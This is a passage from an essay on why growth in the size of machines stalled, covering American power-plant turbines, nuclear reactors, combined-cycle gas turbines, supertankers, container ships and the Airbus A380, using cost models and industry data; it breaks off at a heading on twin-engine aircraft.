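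Efficiency levelled off first. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the efficiency of any heat engine has a ceiling:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

The theoretical limit on a steam plant's efficiency depends on the temperatures of its steam and cooling water, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 1,000°F (811 K) and cooling water at 300 K, the limit is 63%. Making the steam 100°F hotter raises the limit to 65%, which would save about 4% of the fuel. A practical steam cycle has a lower limit, about 48%, because much of the heat enters the water well below the peak temperature. The best plants reached 40%, and the national average levelled off at about 33% in the late 1950s.

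The limits of metals made further progress expensive. Drawing on Hirsh, Gordon reports that steam in a typical 1960s unit was 100 degrees hotter than in a 1950s one, and that this made corrosion 50 times as active. Metal parts began to crack in ways operators had not seen before. Steels that could withstand the heat cost too much to be justified by the fuel they saved.

Manufacturers therefore relied more on size, which caused other problems. The outward force on a turbine blade equals the blade's mass times its distance from the shaft times the square of the rotation speed. In large units, the force on a seven-pound blade could reach 33 tons. Large machines also take longer to cool for repairs and to reheat afterwards.

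Before the Second World War, manufacturers usually ran each new size for some years and fixed its faults before attempting the next. After the war, demand grew so fast that they began designing the next size before the last one had run. Hirsh calls the earlier method "design by experience" and the later one "design by extrapolation". Extrapolation is dangerous when unit size grows quickly. If a unit takes four years to build and its faults take another two to appear, and the record doubles every five years, manufacturers will be selling units more than twice as large by the time they learn what was wrong with the first.

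Some engineers noticed the danger. At a conference in 1955, one warned that "size has now outrun progress" in metallurgy. Simpson wrote in Westinghouse Engineer in 1966 that the savings of the previous 15 years might not continue for another 15. He listed obstacles that could suddenly raise costs, including generator rotors too wide to withstand their own rotation and parts too large to ship by rail. But in the same issue, the head of Westinghouse's steam divisions predicted that larger plants would keep reducing construction cost per kilowatt, while conceding that efficiency would improve much more slowly. His forecast about size was too optimistic. Still, Hirsh's criticism seems fairer to the utility managers than to the engineers who supplied them.

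### Breakdowns and construction costs

According to Hirsh, units larger than 600 MW were out of service up to five times as much as units of about 100 MW. The economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose found a smaller difference among American coal units. Units of 100 MW were available 82.8% of the time on average from 1969 to 1980, and units of 900 MW were available 62.6% of the time, so the larger units had about twice as much downtime.

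Even the smaller difference removes much of the advantage of size. Under the three-quarters rule, a 900 MW unit costs 42% less per kilowatt than a 100 MW one, but only 24% less per available kilowatt. With an exponent of 0.85, the median of published estimates for coal plants, the saving per available kilowatt is 5%. The owner of the larger unit must also keep more spare capacity, which could easily cost more than this saving.

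Many of the large units were "supercritical": they used steam at more than 3,200 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which water turns to steam without boiling. Supercritical units made up 63% of new installations in 1970–74 but only 6% in 1981–82. Plant managers blamed them for constant repairs, but size was apparently a bigger problem than supercritical pressure. Gordon notes that, in Joskow and Rose's results, enlarging an ordinary unit from 500 to 900 MW reduced availability more than making a unit supercritical without changing its size.

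Joskow and Rose (1984) analysed more than 400 coal units that opened between 1960 and 1980. They concluded that utilities gave up supercritical technology because it performed badly and because utilities expected much less growth in demand. They considered high construction costs at large scale an unlikely reason.

An earlier study, *Electric Utility Generating Equipment* (Gordon 1990), seems to contradict this. It compared the cost of boilers and turbines at new plants. Until the mid-1960s, doubling a plant's capacity cut equipment cost per kilowatt by 10 to 13%. After that, doubling capacity made no significant difference, and the best estimate was a small increase. The cost-capacity exponent, b, rose from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about 1.05.

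Joskow and Rose's evidence is probably better on this point because they had data on individual units and the technology each one used. Gordon's data covered whole plants and omitted steam pressure and pollution equipment. If the larger plants of the 1970s had more pollution equipment, that could have hidden a saving from size that still existed.

Both studies found that cost trends worsened in general. In Gordon's sample, equipment at new plants cost $120 per kilowatt in 1957–59, $89 in 1967–69 and $346 in the early 1980s. After inflation, that was a fall of about 40% followed by a rise of about 60%. Average plant size changed little after the early 1970s, so size alone can't explain the rise.

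### What happened inside the plants

Gordon later studied 401 American plants that burned coal, oil or gas, using data from 1948 to 1987. Output per employee grew by 7.5% a year until 1968, then fell by 0.4% a year. It fell especially sharply at new plants, from 39 million kWh for those opened in 1966–68 to 13 million for those opened in 1986–87, although by then only about two plants a year were entering the sample. The efficiency of new plants also fell, from about 35% for those opened in 1963–67 to 32% for those opened in 1983–86.

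These comparisons mix several causes, so Gordon used regressions to estimate how many employees a plant needed given its size, use, fuel and age. For plants of the same size and use, each new generation needed fewer workers until 1967 and more afterwards. Older plants also began to need more workers after 1968, which a problem confined to new designs would not explain.

For coal plants, annual productivity growth was 5.9 percentage points lower in 1968–87 than in 1958–68. Gordon attributed 8.0 points of the slowdown to the design of plants, 1.2 to changes in how they operated and almost nothing to how heavily utilities used them. These add up to more than the total because other factors and unexplained error offset 3.1 points. That offset is more than half the size of the slowdown, which is a good reason to treat the breakdown as approximate. The design category also covers anything that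 made newer plants need more workers, including pollution equipment missing from the data.

Gordon then telephoned 24 plants whose staffing was far from what the regressions predicted. Most of the managers thought economies of scale had run out, though one put the best unit size at 600–650 MW and another at up to 1,100 MW. The manager of Homer City in Pennsylvania said manufacturers had sold larger units by extrapolating from smaller ones and assuring buyers that the bigger ones needed no extra maintenance. For a later unit, Homer City specified slower-moving gas and boiler tubes that were a third thicker.

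Gordon's interviews are unrepresentative. All 12 managers he called in 1982 ran plants with far more staff than predicted, so he was bound to hear about breakdowns. In 1990 he also called managers of plants with unusually few staff. Only two of those plants had supercritical boilers, and one of them was on the list by mistake because the government's figures understated its staff.

Poor operation is a less likely explanation. *The performance of coal-burning electric generating units in the United States* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1987) found that large utilities with their own design and engineering staff seemed to get better performance from their units. Large firms were also likely to adopt new generating technology, according to *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (1988). The early supercritical units therefore often went to companies that should have been good at running them.

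### Whether demand, rules or finance stopped the growth

Demand growth fell sharply after the oil shock of 1973. Output in the utility sector rose by 6.1% a year from 1968 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year over the next five years. A utility with 10,000 MW of demand needs about two years of 6% growth to use all of a new 1,300 MW unit, but about 12 years at 1% growth. IEEE Spectrum (1975) reported that forecasting electricity demand had turned from a popular game into a cautious exercise for experts, and that utilities were running short of cash.

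New plants ran at 59% of their full output in 1966–68 and at 42% in the late 1970s. That drop alone raises the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour by 40%. Weak demand and breakdowns both reduce output, so these percentages cannot be used to separate their effects.

Weak demand cannot have started the slowdown, because growth in the record unit size slowed from 15% a year to 3% between 1965 and 1973, and utilities had ordered the units that opened in those years well before the oil shock. But weak demand may have prevented a recovery. The unplanned outage rate of Westinghouse equipment after its first year fell from 9% for equipment shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5% for equipment shipped in 1980–84. Manufacturers had evidently learned to make reliable machines again, yet American units did not resume their growth. By then utilities were ordering few units of any size, so nobody could tell whether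 they would have trusted a 2,000 MW unit.

Strict federal air pollution rules date from 1970, too late to explain the faults of equipment built in the 1960s, but they mattered more afterwards. Utilities had to switch to coal with less sulphur and often less energy, and to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust and need a lot of maintenance. Gordon estimated that by 1987 a coal plant needed 85% more workers than the earlier trend implied, after accounting for its size and date of construction. No manager attributed more than a quarter of the workforce to pollution equipment. Gordon concluded that the rules explained at most a third of the increase, but he based that estimate on a handful of telephone calls.

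High interest rates raise the capital charge for every plant. They favour small units mainly because large ones take longer to build and so accrue more interest during construction. NRRI's *Construction Cost Overruns* (1980), written at a research institute for utility regulators, discusses interest rates alongside inflation and new safety and air-quality rules as sources of rising costs. Neither Gordon nor Joskow and Rose isolated the effect of interest rates on the choice of unit size.

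Regulation may also have encouraged utilities to overspend. An American regulator typically let a utility charge enough to cover its expenses plus a fixed return on the capital it had invested. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that if the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising money, a utility can profit by investing more capital than it needs. With an allowed return of 8% and a cost of 6%, every extra $100 million of capital earns the owners $2 million a year. If higher interest rates push the cost to 10% and the allowed return stays at 8%, the same investment loses $2 million a year. Regulation could therefore have encouraged construction in the 1960s and discouraged it in the late 1970s.

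This theory explains expensive plants better than it explains large ones. A utility that wanted to inflate its investment would do better to buy several small units, which cost more per kilowatt. The theory is a more natural fit for the attempt to save fuel with costly high-pressure boilers. Roth thought the theory would be more credible if expensive innovations did not bring matching gains in efficiency, but he did not measure whether those innovations were profitable.

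Comparisons with other countries suggest that the problem lay in American equipment and practice. Europe and Japan also suffered the oil shocks, but their electricity industries deteriorated less. Hirsh describes European manufacturers as more cautious about new designs. This evidence is still thin, since Gordon suggested a proper comparison as future work. Most likely, unreliable machines ended the growth in size, and weak demand, new rules and high borrowing costs then kept it from restarting. In 1987, Joskow wrote in *Productivity Growth and Technical Change in the Generation of Electricity* that both had virtually ceased over the previous decade.

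### Nuclear reactors

Reactor builders took larger steps with less experience. America's first large commercial reactors produced about 200 MW each in 1960. In 1966 TVA ordered reactors of more than 1,000 MW for its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the first of them entered commercial service in 1974. Coal units had taken from the 1920s to the 1960s to grow by the same amount. Nuclear power had the shortest trial period of any energy technology in Wilson's comparison.

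Reactors that opened in the 1980s typically cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those that opened around 1970. It's hard to say how much of this was due to size, because the larger reactors were mostly built later, when other changes were raising costs. Regulators changed their safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and long delays added to interest costs.

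### Gas turbines

The next big gain in efficiency came from a different machine. A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin its blades directly. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine converts 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam cycle converts 35% of the heat that remains, the plant's efficiency is:

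0.38 + 0.62 × 0.35 = 0.60

That is well above the steam cycle's 48% ceiling, because gas enters a gas turbine much hotter than steam from a boiler enters a steam turbine. Westinghouse had advertised a related design in the same 1966 issue that covered the limits of size, a 200 MW plant for hours of peak demand at no more than $60 per kilowatt. It injected its steam into the gas turbine and needed no condenser.

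Combined-cycle plants did not take over for another 25 years. American law restricted the use of gas in new power stations from 1978 to 1987, and the turbines had to improve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Power Plants*, developers relied heavily on gas in the 1990s, and combined-cycle plants became the most common type of large gas plant. A typical plant had a capacity of a few hundred megawatts and could be running in two or three years, because the turbines arrived from the factory nearly complete. Developers could add capacity in small steps and no longer had to guess demand a decade ahead. Gas turbines have since grown too, and manufacturers now sell single machines of more than 500 MW.

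### The current record

Steam turbines eventually passed 1,300 MW, mostly at nuclear plants outside the United States. France opened units of about 1,500 MW at Chooz in the late 1990s. The largest in service are two turbine-generators of about 1,750 MW each at the Taishan nuclear plant in China, where the reactors started commercial operation in 2018 and 2019. China also has a 1,350 MW coal unit at Pingshan. The largest American unit is the Grand Gulf reactor in Mississippi, at about 1,400 MW after an upgrade.

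So 1,300 MW was not a physical limit, though Taishan's turbines have an advantage over American ones. They turn 1,500 times a minute to match China's 50-hertz grid, while large nuclear turbines on the American 60-hertz grid turn 1,800 times. Blade stress grows with the square of the blade's tip speed, so at the same stress the slower turbine can be 20% wider and pass steam through 44% more area. By that measure, the blades in Taishan's 1,750 MW turbines are under about as much stress as those in a 1,200 MW turbine would be in the United States. Even with this advantage, the largest unit in the world has grown by only 35% since Cumberland opened, a rate at which size doubles in about a century.

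## Supertankers: the size peak of the 1970s and the return to smaller ships

Oil tankers, like American steam turbines, grew quickly after the Second World War and stopped growing in the 1970s. The large turbines broke down too often. The largest tankers, however, could carry oil more cheaply than any earlier ship when full, but after 1973 it became much harder to find enough oil to fill them.

Shipowners measure a tanker by its deadweight tonnage, the weight it can carry, which includes fuel, water and stores as well as cargo (Hoye, 1966, *Big—Bigger—Biggest?*). Seawise Giant, the largest tanker ever built, had a deadweight of about 565,000 tonnes. The Shipyard Blog's *Supertankers* gives 657,000 tonnes, but that figure includes the weight of the ship itself.

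### From 16,000 to 565,000 tonnes

By 1939 most new tankers were between 10,000 and 12,000 tonnes. During the war, American shipyards mass-produced a 16,000-tonne design called the T2. Owners ordered much larger ships after the war. The table combines figures from The Geography of Transport Systems' *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker* and MarineLink (1999) with the size of the French Batillus class.

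| Ship | Year | Deadweight (tonnes) | Doubling time since the previous ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 1942 | 16,000 | – |
| Universe Apollo | 1959 | 100,000 | 6.4 years |
| Idemitsu Maru | 1966 | 206,000 | 6.7 years |
| Batillus | 1976 | 555,000 | 7.0 years |
| Seawise Giant | 1980 | 565,000 | almost no growth |

A few earlier tankers were larger than the T2, so the first doubling time is probably too short. Growth was also uneven in the last decade. Universe Ireland reached 332,000 tonnes in 1968, so nearly half the growth between Idemitsu Maru and Batillus came in the first two years.

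Batillus could carry 35 times as much as a T2 tanker. A tanker's construction cost rises as the 0.6 power of its size, according to one published estimate. If so, Batillus cost about eight times as much to build as a T2 at constant prices. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending then accounts for 60% of the growth in capacity, and economies of scale account for the other 40%.

Customers could easily support that spending while oil shipments were booming. According to the economic historian Stig Tenold, demand for tanker transport grew by about 17% a year in the decade before 1974. At that rate it doubled every 4.4 years, faster than the size of the largest ship, so each record tanker tended to be a smaller share of the market than the last.

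### The best size for a voyage

At sea, a larger ship costs less per tonne of cargo because it needs less steel and engine power per tonne and hardly any more crew. In port the advantage can reverse, because an expensive ship earns nothing while it waits. On an ordinary cargo ship, the number of cranes that can work at once depends on the ship's length, which grows only as the cube root of its capacity. A ship with eight times the capacity has room for only about twice as many cranes, so loading it takes roughly four times as long.

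The economists Jan Owen Jansson and Dan Shneerson turned this trade-off into a model in 1982. Choi (1983), in *A Merchant Ship Size Optimization Model*, sets out the estimates behind it. Cost per tonne rises roughly with the square root of ship size in port and falls with the square root of ship size at sea:

cost per tonne = p√S + qD ÷ √S

S is the ship's size, D is the length of the round trip, and p and q depend on prices and on how fast the port handles cargo. The cost per tonne is lowest when its two parts are equal, at S = qD ÷ p. Doubling the distance therefore doubles the best size but raises this minimum cost by only 41%.

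Choi applied a more detailed version to a general cargo ship, using costs from 1977. The best size is about 8,200 tonnes for a round trip of 4,000 miles and about 15,500 tonnes for one of 8,000 miles. If the port handles cargo 2.5 times as fast, the best size for the longer trip rises to about 36,000 tonnes under the same equations.

Under the simple formula, misjudging the best size also adds little to costs. A ship twice the best size costs 6% more per tonne, and one four times the best size costs 25% more. An owner who expects longer voyages or faster ports therefore has little reason to be cautious about size, as long as the ship sails full.

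Oil is much easier to handle than boxes and sacks, because pumps can empty a large tanker quickly. Bernacki (2021), in *Revealing the Impact of Increased Tanker Size on Shipping Costs*, found that port costs per tonne also fell with size for tankers of 25,000 to 300,000 tonnes. Doubling a tanker's size cut its total cost per tonne by about 37%. If port costs also fall with size, the formula no longer gives a best size, so the limit on tanker size must have come from costs the formula leaves out.

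Draught, the depth of a ship below the waterline, is one of these. For ships of the same shape, draught grows as the cube root of capacity. Idemitsu Maru needed 17.7 m of water when fully loaded. Scaling that ship up to 565,000 tonnes gives a draught of 24.8 m, close to Seawise Giant's actual 24.6 m. Few ports were that deep, and a million-tonne tanker, which some companies discussed, would have needed about 30 m. Building deeper terminals and larger dry docks was possible but cost money.

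Insurers also charged more per tonne for very large ships. Choi cites a 1971 estimate that insurance costs for tankers over 100,000 tonnes rose as the 1.25 power of size, so doubling the size raised the cost per tonne by 19%. Insurance was a small part of the total cost, so this increase alone would not have stopped anyone from building larger ships.

Whether the owner could fill the ship mattered much more. If Bernacki's estimate holds beyond the sizes it covers, a 555,000-tonne tanker costs about 22% more per voyage than a 300,000-tonne one, so it needs at least 370,000 tonnes of cargo to match the cost per tonne of the smaller ship when full. If voyage costs instead rise as the 0.6 power of size, it needs about 430,000 tonnes. MarineLink describes two million barrels, roughly 270,000 tonnes, as a common cargo. The larger ship would cost more to carry that cargo in either case.

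Voyage length still matters for tankers because waiting for a full cargo or transferring oil to smaller ships costs about the same however far the ship has travelled. A large tanker saves more at sea on a longer voyage, which offsets more of that cost.

### The Suez Canal and the boom of 1973

Egypt closed the Suez Canal for about six months after the 1956 war and again from 1967 to 1975. Before the closures, the canal could take tankers of up to about 65,000 tonnes. With it closed, a tanker sailing from the Persian Gulf to northern Europe had to go around Africa, which lengthened the trip from about 6,500 to 11,000 nautical miles. Under the simple formula, the longer trip raises the best tanker size by about 70%. Owners also no longer had a reason to keep their ships small enough for the canal.

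Clarkson's *Where Were You in 1973 When VLCCs Really Rocked?* (2013) reports that orders in the 1973 boom came to 105 million tonnes, equal to 60% of the existing fleet. A VLCC, or very large crude carrier, is a tanker of roughly 200,000 to 320,000 tonnes.

Private shipowners and their lenders provided most of the money, with some encouragement from governments. Norway had the world's largest independent tanker fleet and taxed shipping profits heavily, but companies that kept reinvesting in new ships paid almost no tax. The owners also seem to have liked risk. Tenold describes a 1970 experiment in which two economists offered Scandinavian tanker owners hypothetical investments. All but one owner preferred the risky choices to safe ones with the same expected return. A journal editor rejected the article about the experiment because he did not believe such company directors existed.

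Forecasters gave them little reason to worry. In 1970 a report from the Norwegian Research Council estimated that the world would need 450 million tonnes of tankers in 1985, with a low estimate of 395 million. Even the low estimate was about three times the actual need.

### Idle ships and early scrapping

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and the price of oil soared. The shock that slowed demand for electricity hit tankers harder, because oil was their only cargo. By December, freight rates for large tankers had fallen by more than 75%. The value of a modern 220,000-tonne tanker fell from more than $50 million in 1973 to $10 million in 1975.

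Shipyards kept delivering ships owners had ordered during the boom. Choi's fleet figures show that the number of tankers over 300,000 tonnes rose from eight in 1972 to 58 in 1978. When the Suez Canal reopened in June 1975, smaller tankers could take the short route again, so the trade needed fewer ships. The largest tankers still had to go around Africa when fully loaded. New oilfields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico were also closer to customers, and shorter voyages favour smaller ships.

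Owners had laid up 17 million tonnes of tankers by the end of April 1975, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard. FleetLeaks' *VLCC Deliveries to Reach 50-Year High in 2028-29, Says Shipp* (2026) reports 48 million tonnes (573 ships) laid up by the end of that year. Other owners ran their ships slowly or accepted part cargoes, which hid some of the surplus. The surplus peaked in the spring of 1983, when the world had more than 300 million tonnes of tankers and needed about 137 million. By then some modern VLCCs were selling for $3 million.

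The French owners of the four Batillus-class ships ordered them before the price shock, but the ships entered service between 1976 and 1979. The owners scrapped Pierre Guillaumat in 1983, Batillus in 1985 and Bellamya in 1986, after only six to ten years. The fourth, Prairial, lasted until 2003. Seawise Giant began as a tanker of about 420,000 tonnes, and its buyer had it lengthened. It spent its last years as a floating oil store and was scrapped in 2010.

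In 1980 Chevron instead shrank four of its tankers from 212,000 to 150,000 tonnes by cutting out part of their middle sections. The shorter ships used less fuel and could enter shallower harbours, and the work cost far less than new ships.

Of the three ways growth can end, this looks most like a shortage of customers. A full giant was still cheap to run per tonne, and money was plentiful in 1973. The average tanker was also much smaller than the record holder. MarineLink's *Sun Releases Analysis Of World Tanker Fleet* (1977) gives an average of 68,200 tonnes, about an eighth of the size of Batillus. As in Wilson's comparison of energy technologies, such a gap suggests that customers' needs varied.

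### Why tankers settled near 300,000 tonnes

The collapse in demand explains why nobody ordered giant tankers in the late 1970s, but not why orders for them never resumed. World oil demand is now almost double what it was in 1973, according to Argus Media (2024), and owners have ordered hundreds of VLCCs since the mid-1980s, almost all of them close to 300,000 tonnes.

A tanker of that size can carry the usual cargo of two million barrels. Its draught, scaled from that of Idemitsu Maru, is about 20 m. This is just under the limit of roughly 20.5 m for the Strait of Malacca, which is on the main route from the Persian Gulf to East Asia. A larger ship would have to take a longer route or sail partly empty, and could use fewer ports.

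One owner, the Greek company Hellespont, tested the market for larger ships with four tankers of about 441,000 tonnes, delivered in 2002 and 2003. They were the first of their kind in roughly 25 years. They were too wide even for the new locks of the Panama Canal and could pass through Suez only without cargo. Within a decade, most had become floating storage.

The boom of 2026 is an even better test because it resembles 1973. War between the United States and Iran has virtually closed the Strait of Hormuz, and refiners in Asia and Europe are replacing Gulf oil with supplies from farther away. MarineLink's *Supertanker Orders Surge as US-Iran War Reshapes Oil Trade* (2026) reports that owners had ordered 217 VLCCs by mid-September, at about $130 million each, and that VLCCs were earning more than $500,000 a day. By late October, about 319 were on order, equal to 34% of the fleet. Shipyards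 had delivered only one VLCC in 2024 and six in 2025.

Although voyages are longer and owners have plenty of cash, they are not ordering record-sized ships. In November a Chinese company ordered 16 tankers of 307,000 tonnes each for $2.01 billion, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *COSCO SHIPPING Development Orders 16 VLCCs* (2026). Unlike American demand for turbines, tanker demand recovered, and owners bought more ships of the same size.

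Shipowners may still be buying too many supertankers. Bloomberg's *Newbuild Supertanker Orders Hit Record High, Surpassing 2008 Peak* (2026) notes that the previous ordering record led to a glut. But the fleet is much older than it was in 1973, so many of the new ships could replace existing ones rather than add to them.

### Container ships kept growing

Container ships, unlike tankers, kept getting larger. The industry measures their capacity in TEU, the number of standard twenty-foot containers a ship can hold. A ship of 8,063 TEU astonished the industry in 2003, according to Fortune (2015). The largest ships reached about 18,000 TEU in 2013, which implies a doubling time of 8.6 years over that decade, and about 24,000 TEU in 2020.

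Few people in the industry expected this. Notteboom and Pallis describe a 1999 survey in which 78% of shipping lines thought ships would not exceed 12,000 TEU. Academic studies of the time put the best size for the Europe-East Asia route at about 8,000 TEU. Both groups expected slow ports to cancel the savings at sea, as in Jansson and Shneerson's model.

But the ports bought more and faster cranes, dredged deeper channels and generally did not charge large ships extra for the trouble they caused. Jean-Paul Rodrigue points out in PortEconomics that shipping lines keep the savings from larger ships while terminals, railways and trucking companies bear many of the costs. The cheapest ship size for a shipping line can therefore be larger than the cheapest for the whole transport system. Some tanker ports also expanded for the giant tankers of the 1970s, but demand for those ships disappeared.

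Container ships are also easier to enlarge without making them much deeper, because containers are light for their volume and crews can stack them on deck. A 24,000-TEU ship delivered in March 2026 is 399 m long and 61.3 m wide but has a design draught of only 14.5 m, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's largest LNG dual-fuel container ship delivered* (2026). That is 10 m less than Seawise Giant's draught. A shipping line can also fill a container ship with goods from thousands of customers, none of whom needs a whole shipload.

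World trade also collapsed in 2008 and 2009, but the container ships that followed were larger. Hyundai Heavy Industries built 82 ships of more than 10,000 TEU between 2010 and early 2015, and received orders for only five in the 5,000-TEU range. Fuel was expensive and freight rates were low, so shipping lines wanted the lowest possible cost per container. Because trade recovered, they could expect to fill the ships. Tanker demand, by contrast, fell by almost 60% between 1974 and 1985.

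Container ships now seem to have levelled off in size too. The record has risen by less than 2% since 2020, to 24,346 TEU. When Maersk, one of the largest shipping lines, ordered its biggest ships yet in November 2026, it chose the 24,000-TEU class that competitors already had, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maersk Accelerates Expansion by Ordering Its Largest Vessels* (2026). The rest of the fleet is still growing. Owners had a record 11.8 million TEU of ships on order at the end of February 2026, according to BIMCO's *Container ship order book hits new record high with 11.8m TEU* (2026), and large ships are replacing smaller ones on many routes.

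A still larger ship might save a little more. Notteboom and Pallis summarise a 2019 study that compared ships of 18,000, 20,000 and 25,000 TEU on routes between Europe and East Asia. The largest had the lowest cost per container and was slightly more profitable, even in a weak market. But it lost that advantage when it sailed with many empty spaces, and at very low speeds the three sizes were about equally profitable. Because the gains are so small, shipping lines have little reason to press ports to dredge again and install larger cranes. Still, the forecasts of 1999 are a good reason not to treat 24,000 TEU as a permanent limit.

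## Airliners: from the Boeing 747 to the Airbus A380

Airliners, like container ships, carry many small customers at once, and the number of people flying each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2007. Yet the largest airliner barely grew for 37 years after the Boeing 747 entered service in 1970, until the much larger Airbus A380 entered service in 2007. The table gives the approximate number of seats in a typical layout.

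| Aircraft | Entered service | Seats | Doubling time since the previous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | – |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 140 | 8.0 years |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 366 | 8.7 years |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | 525 | 71 years |

If the earlier rate had continued, the largest airliner of 2007 would have had more than 8,000 seats. Seat counts vary with each airline's layout, but the maximum number of passengers that regulators allow shows much the same slowdown. It rose from 550 for the first 747 to 853 for the A380, a doubling time of 58 years.

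The 747 was nearly a disaster too. Pan Am ordered 25 in 1966, but a recession hit air travel as the aircraft arrived. Some airlines replaced seats they could not fill with piano bars, and Boeing cut well over half its workforce. The 747 then had no competitor among very large aircraft for decades. An article by SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that Boeing invested $1.5 billion in the 747 and had sold 950 by 1992, and that analysts credited it with 70% of Boeing's operating profit in the 1990s. Airbus, Boeing's European rival, wanted a share of that profit.

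### Cost per seat and cost per trip

A larger aircraft should cost less per seat, because it still needs only two pilots and one landing slot, and its fuselage has less surface per passenger to build and push through the air. The wings reduce this saving, because their weight tends to grow faster than the lift they provide. Airports also limit wingspan to at most 80 m, and the A380's is just below that limit.

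But an airline pays for the whole trip whether or not it sells the seats. Suppose a 300-seat aircraft costs $90,000 to fly on some route and a 500-seat aircraft costs $127,500. The larger aircraft then costs 15% less per seat ($255 against $300), which implies a cost-capacity exponent of about 0.68. Suppose also that the average fare is $400 and the smaller aircraft flies 85% full.

| | Passengers | Cost per passenger | Profit per trip |
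|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seats, 85% full | 255 | $353 | $12,000 |
| 500 seats, 85% full | 425 | $300 | $42,500 |
| 500 seats, 65% full | 325 | $392 | $2,500 |

The larger aircraft is much more profitable than the smaller one when it is 85% full, but less profitable when it is 65% full. At 65%, it carries 70 more passengers, who bring in $28,000, but the trip costs $37,500 more.

Filling the extra seats may also require cheaper tickets. If the average fare on the larger aircraft falls to $328, its advantage disappears even when it is 85% full. When Lufthansa put the A380 on its Frankfurt–New York route, revenue per passenger fell by almost as much as cost per seat, according to Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End*.

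Frequency also matters, because business travellers pay more for a choice of departure times. Two medium-sized flights a day can therefore earn more than one large one. An airline with two aircraft on a route can also move one elsewhere if demand is lower than expected. Nico Buchholz, who ordered A380s for Lufthansa, said that "you can't send the upper deck somewhere else". Power companies face the same problem when they add capacity in large units.

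### The forecasts and the outcome

Airbus launched the A380 in December 2000. FlightGlobal's *The debate rumbles on over whether there is enough demand* reported that Airbus forecast demand that year for 1,235 passenger aircraft and 315 freighters in the largest class over 20 years. Boeing expected about 500 in total, according to the journalist Jasper. A few years later, Airbus forecast nearly 1,200 passenger aircraft and Boeing about 800 aircraft including freighters, according to Max Kingsley-Jones, an analyst at the aviation data company Cirium. Boeing's figure of 800 probably included aircraft the size of the 747, so the two companies' forecasts did not always cover the same aircraft.

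Airbus delivered 251 A380s, the last in December 2021. Boeing delivered 36 of the 747-8, its final passenger version of the 747, to airlines, bringing the total to 287 very large passenger aircraft. Airbus had overestimated the market about fourfold. It never expected to win every sale, and Kingsley-Jones thinks 600 to 800 A380s was a more realistic target, but even 600 is more than twice the number delivered.

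Boeing was also too optimistic. It expected airlines to take 87 aircraft larger than the 747 in the first ten years, while Airbus expected 330, according to FlightGlobal. Airbus had delivered 23 by the end of 2009, though production delays explain part of the shortfall. Both companies had reasons to bias their forecasts. Airbus needed a large market to justify the project, and its sales chief, John Leahy, suggested that Boeing was publishing low figures to damage it.

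Total demand for aircraft was easier to predict than their size. In Thomas (2017), *Boeing predicts Airbus will not build all its A380 orders*, a Boeing marketing executive says that the company's 1997 forecast of about 23,000 aircraft over 20 years was about right, but that Boeing and Airbus had both expected far more of them to be very large. The market for the giant tankers of the 1970s vanished, whereas the expected airline passengers did arrive, but airlines carried them in smaller aircraft.

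There were signs of this before the launch. Airlines ordered 122 Boeing 747s in 1990 and only 26 in 2000. That comparison exaggerates the decline because 1990 was an exceptional year. SMU's totals imply that orders averaged about 27 a year from 1991 to 1999, so they fell sharply right after 1990 and stayed low even as the economy recovered, which was a bad sign for anyone planning a larger aircraft. By the late 1990s the number of passenger 747s in service was falling too. Airlines were already replacing them with smaller aircraft, which weakened the case Airbus could make that airlines were tired of a 1960s design and would buy a modern replacement.

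### Development cost, delays and one large customer

In 1999 the A380 was expected to cost about $12 billion to develop, and Aviation Strategy's *Manufacturers agree to disagree on demand for large aircraft* (1999) warned that Airbus would be "betting the company". Aviation Week puts the final cost at about €25 billion ($30 billion), and Spaeth (2021), in *Airbus A380*, at €30 billion. Spaeth also writes that taxpayers provided most of the money, a share that seems too high because a 1992 agreement with the United States limited European government loans to a third of development costs.

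If Boeing's $1.5 billion for the 747 was in late-1960s dollars, it was worth about $9 billion in 2007. On that basis, the A380 cost roughly three times as much to develop and had about 1.4 times as many seats. Some of the difference came from mistakes rather than size. Airbus planned to put the aircraft into service in 2005, then lost a year to changes to make it quieter. During assembly, workers found that many cables were too short because design teams in different countries had used different versions of the same software. The first delivery slipped to October 2007.

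At launch, Airbus said the A380 would break even after about 250 sales. It raised that figure to 270 in 2005 and to 420 in 2006, after the wiring problems, but sold only 251. Spread over 251 aircraft, the $30 billion cost is about $120 million each. The planned $12 billion spread over 700 aircraft would have been $17 million each. Airbus had intended to build 45 a year but never built more than 30.

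Nearly half of the A380s went to Emirates, the Dubai airline, which connects long-haul passengers through a single hub. Hardly anyone foresaw this. In 2003 Airbus expected the whole Middle East to take 4% of very large aircraft. In his *September 2000 Newsletter*, the analyst Richard Aboulafia called Singapore Airlines' order the first real one and dismissed Emirates with "Don't ask". China took five, though some at Airbus had hoped to sell hundreds there.

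Airbus depended on Emirates for A380 orders, and in February 2019 the airline cut its outstanding order from 53 aircraft to 14 and bought smaller ones instead. Airbus announced the end of A380 production the same day. *Airbus Ends Production of A380 Superjumbo After Emirates Rethinks Order* (Katz and Kammel, 2019) also reports that there was no second-hand market. When Singapore Airlines returned some of its first A380s, their owner scrapped them for parts.

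### How two engines replaced four

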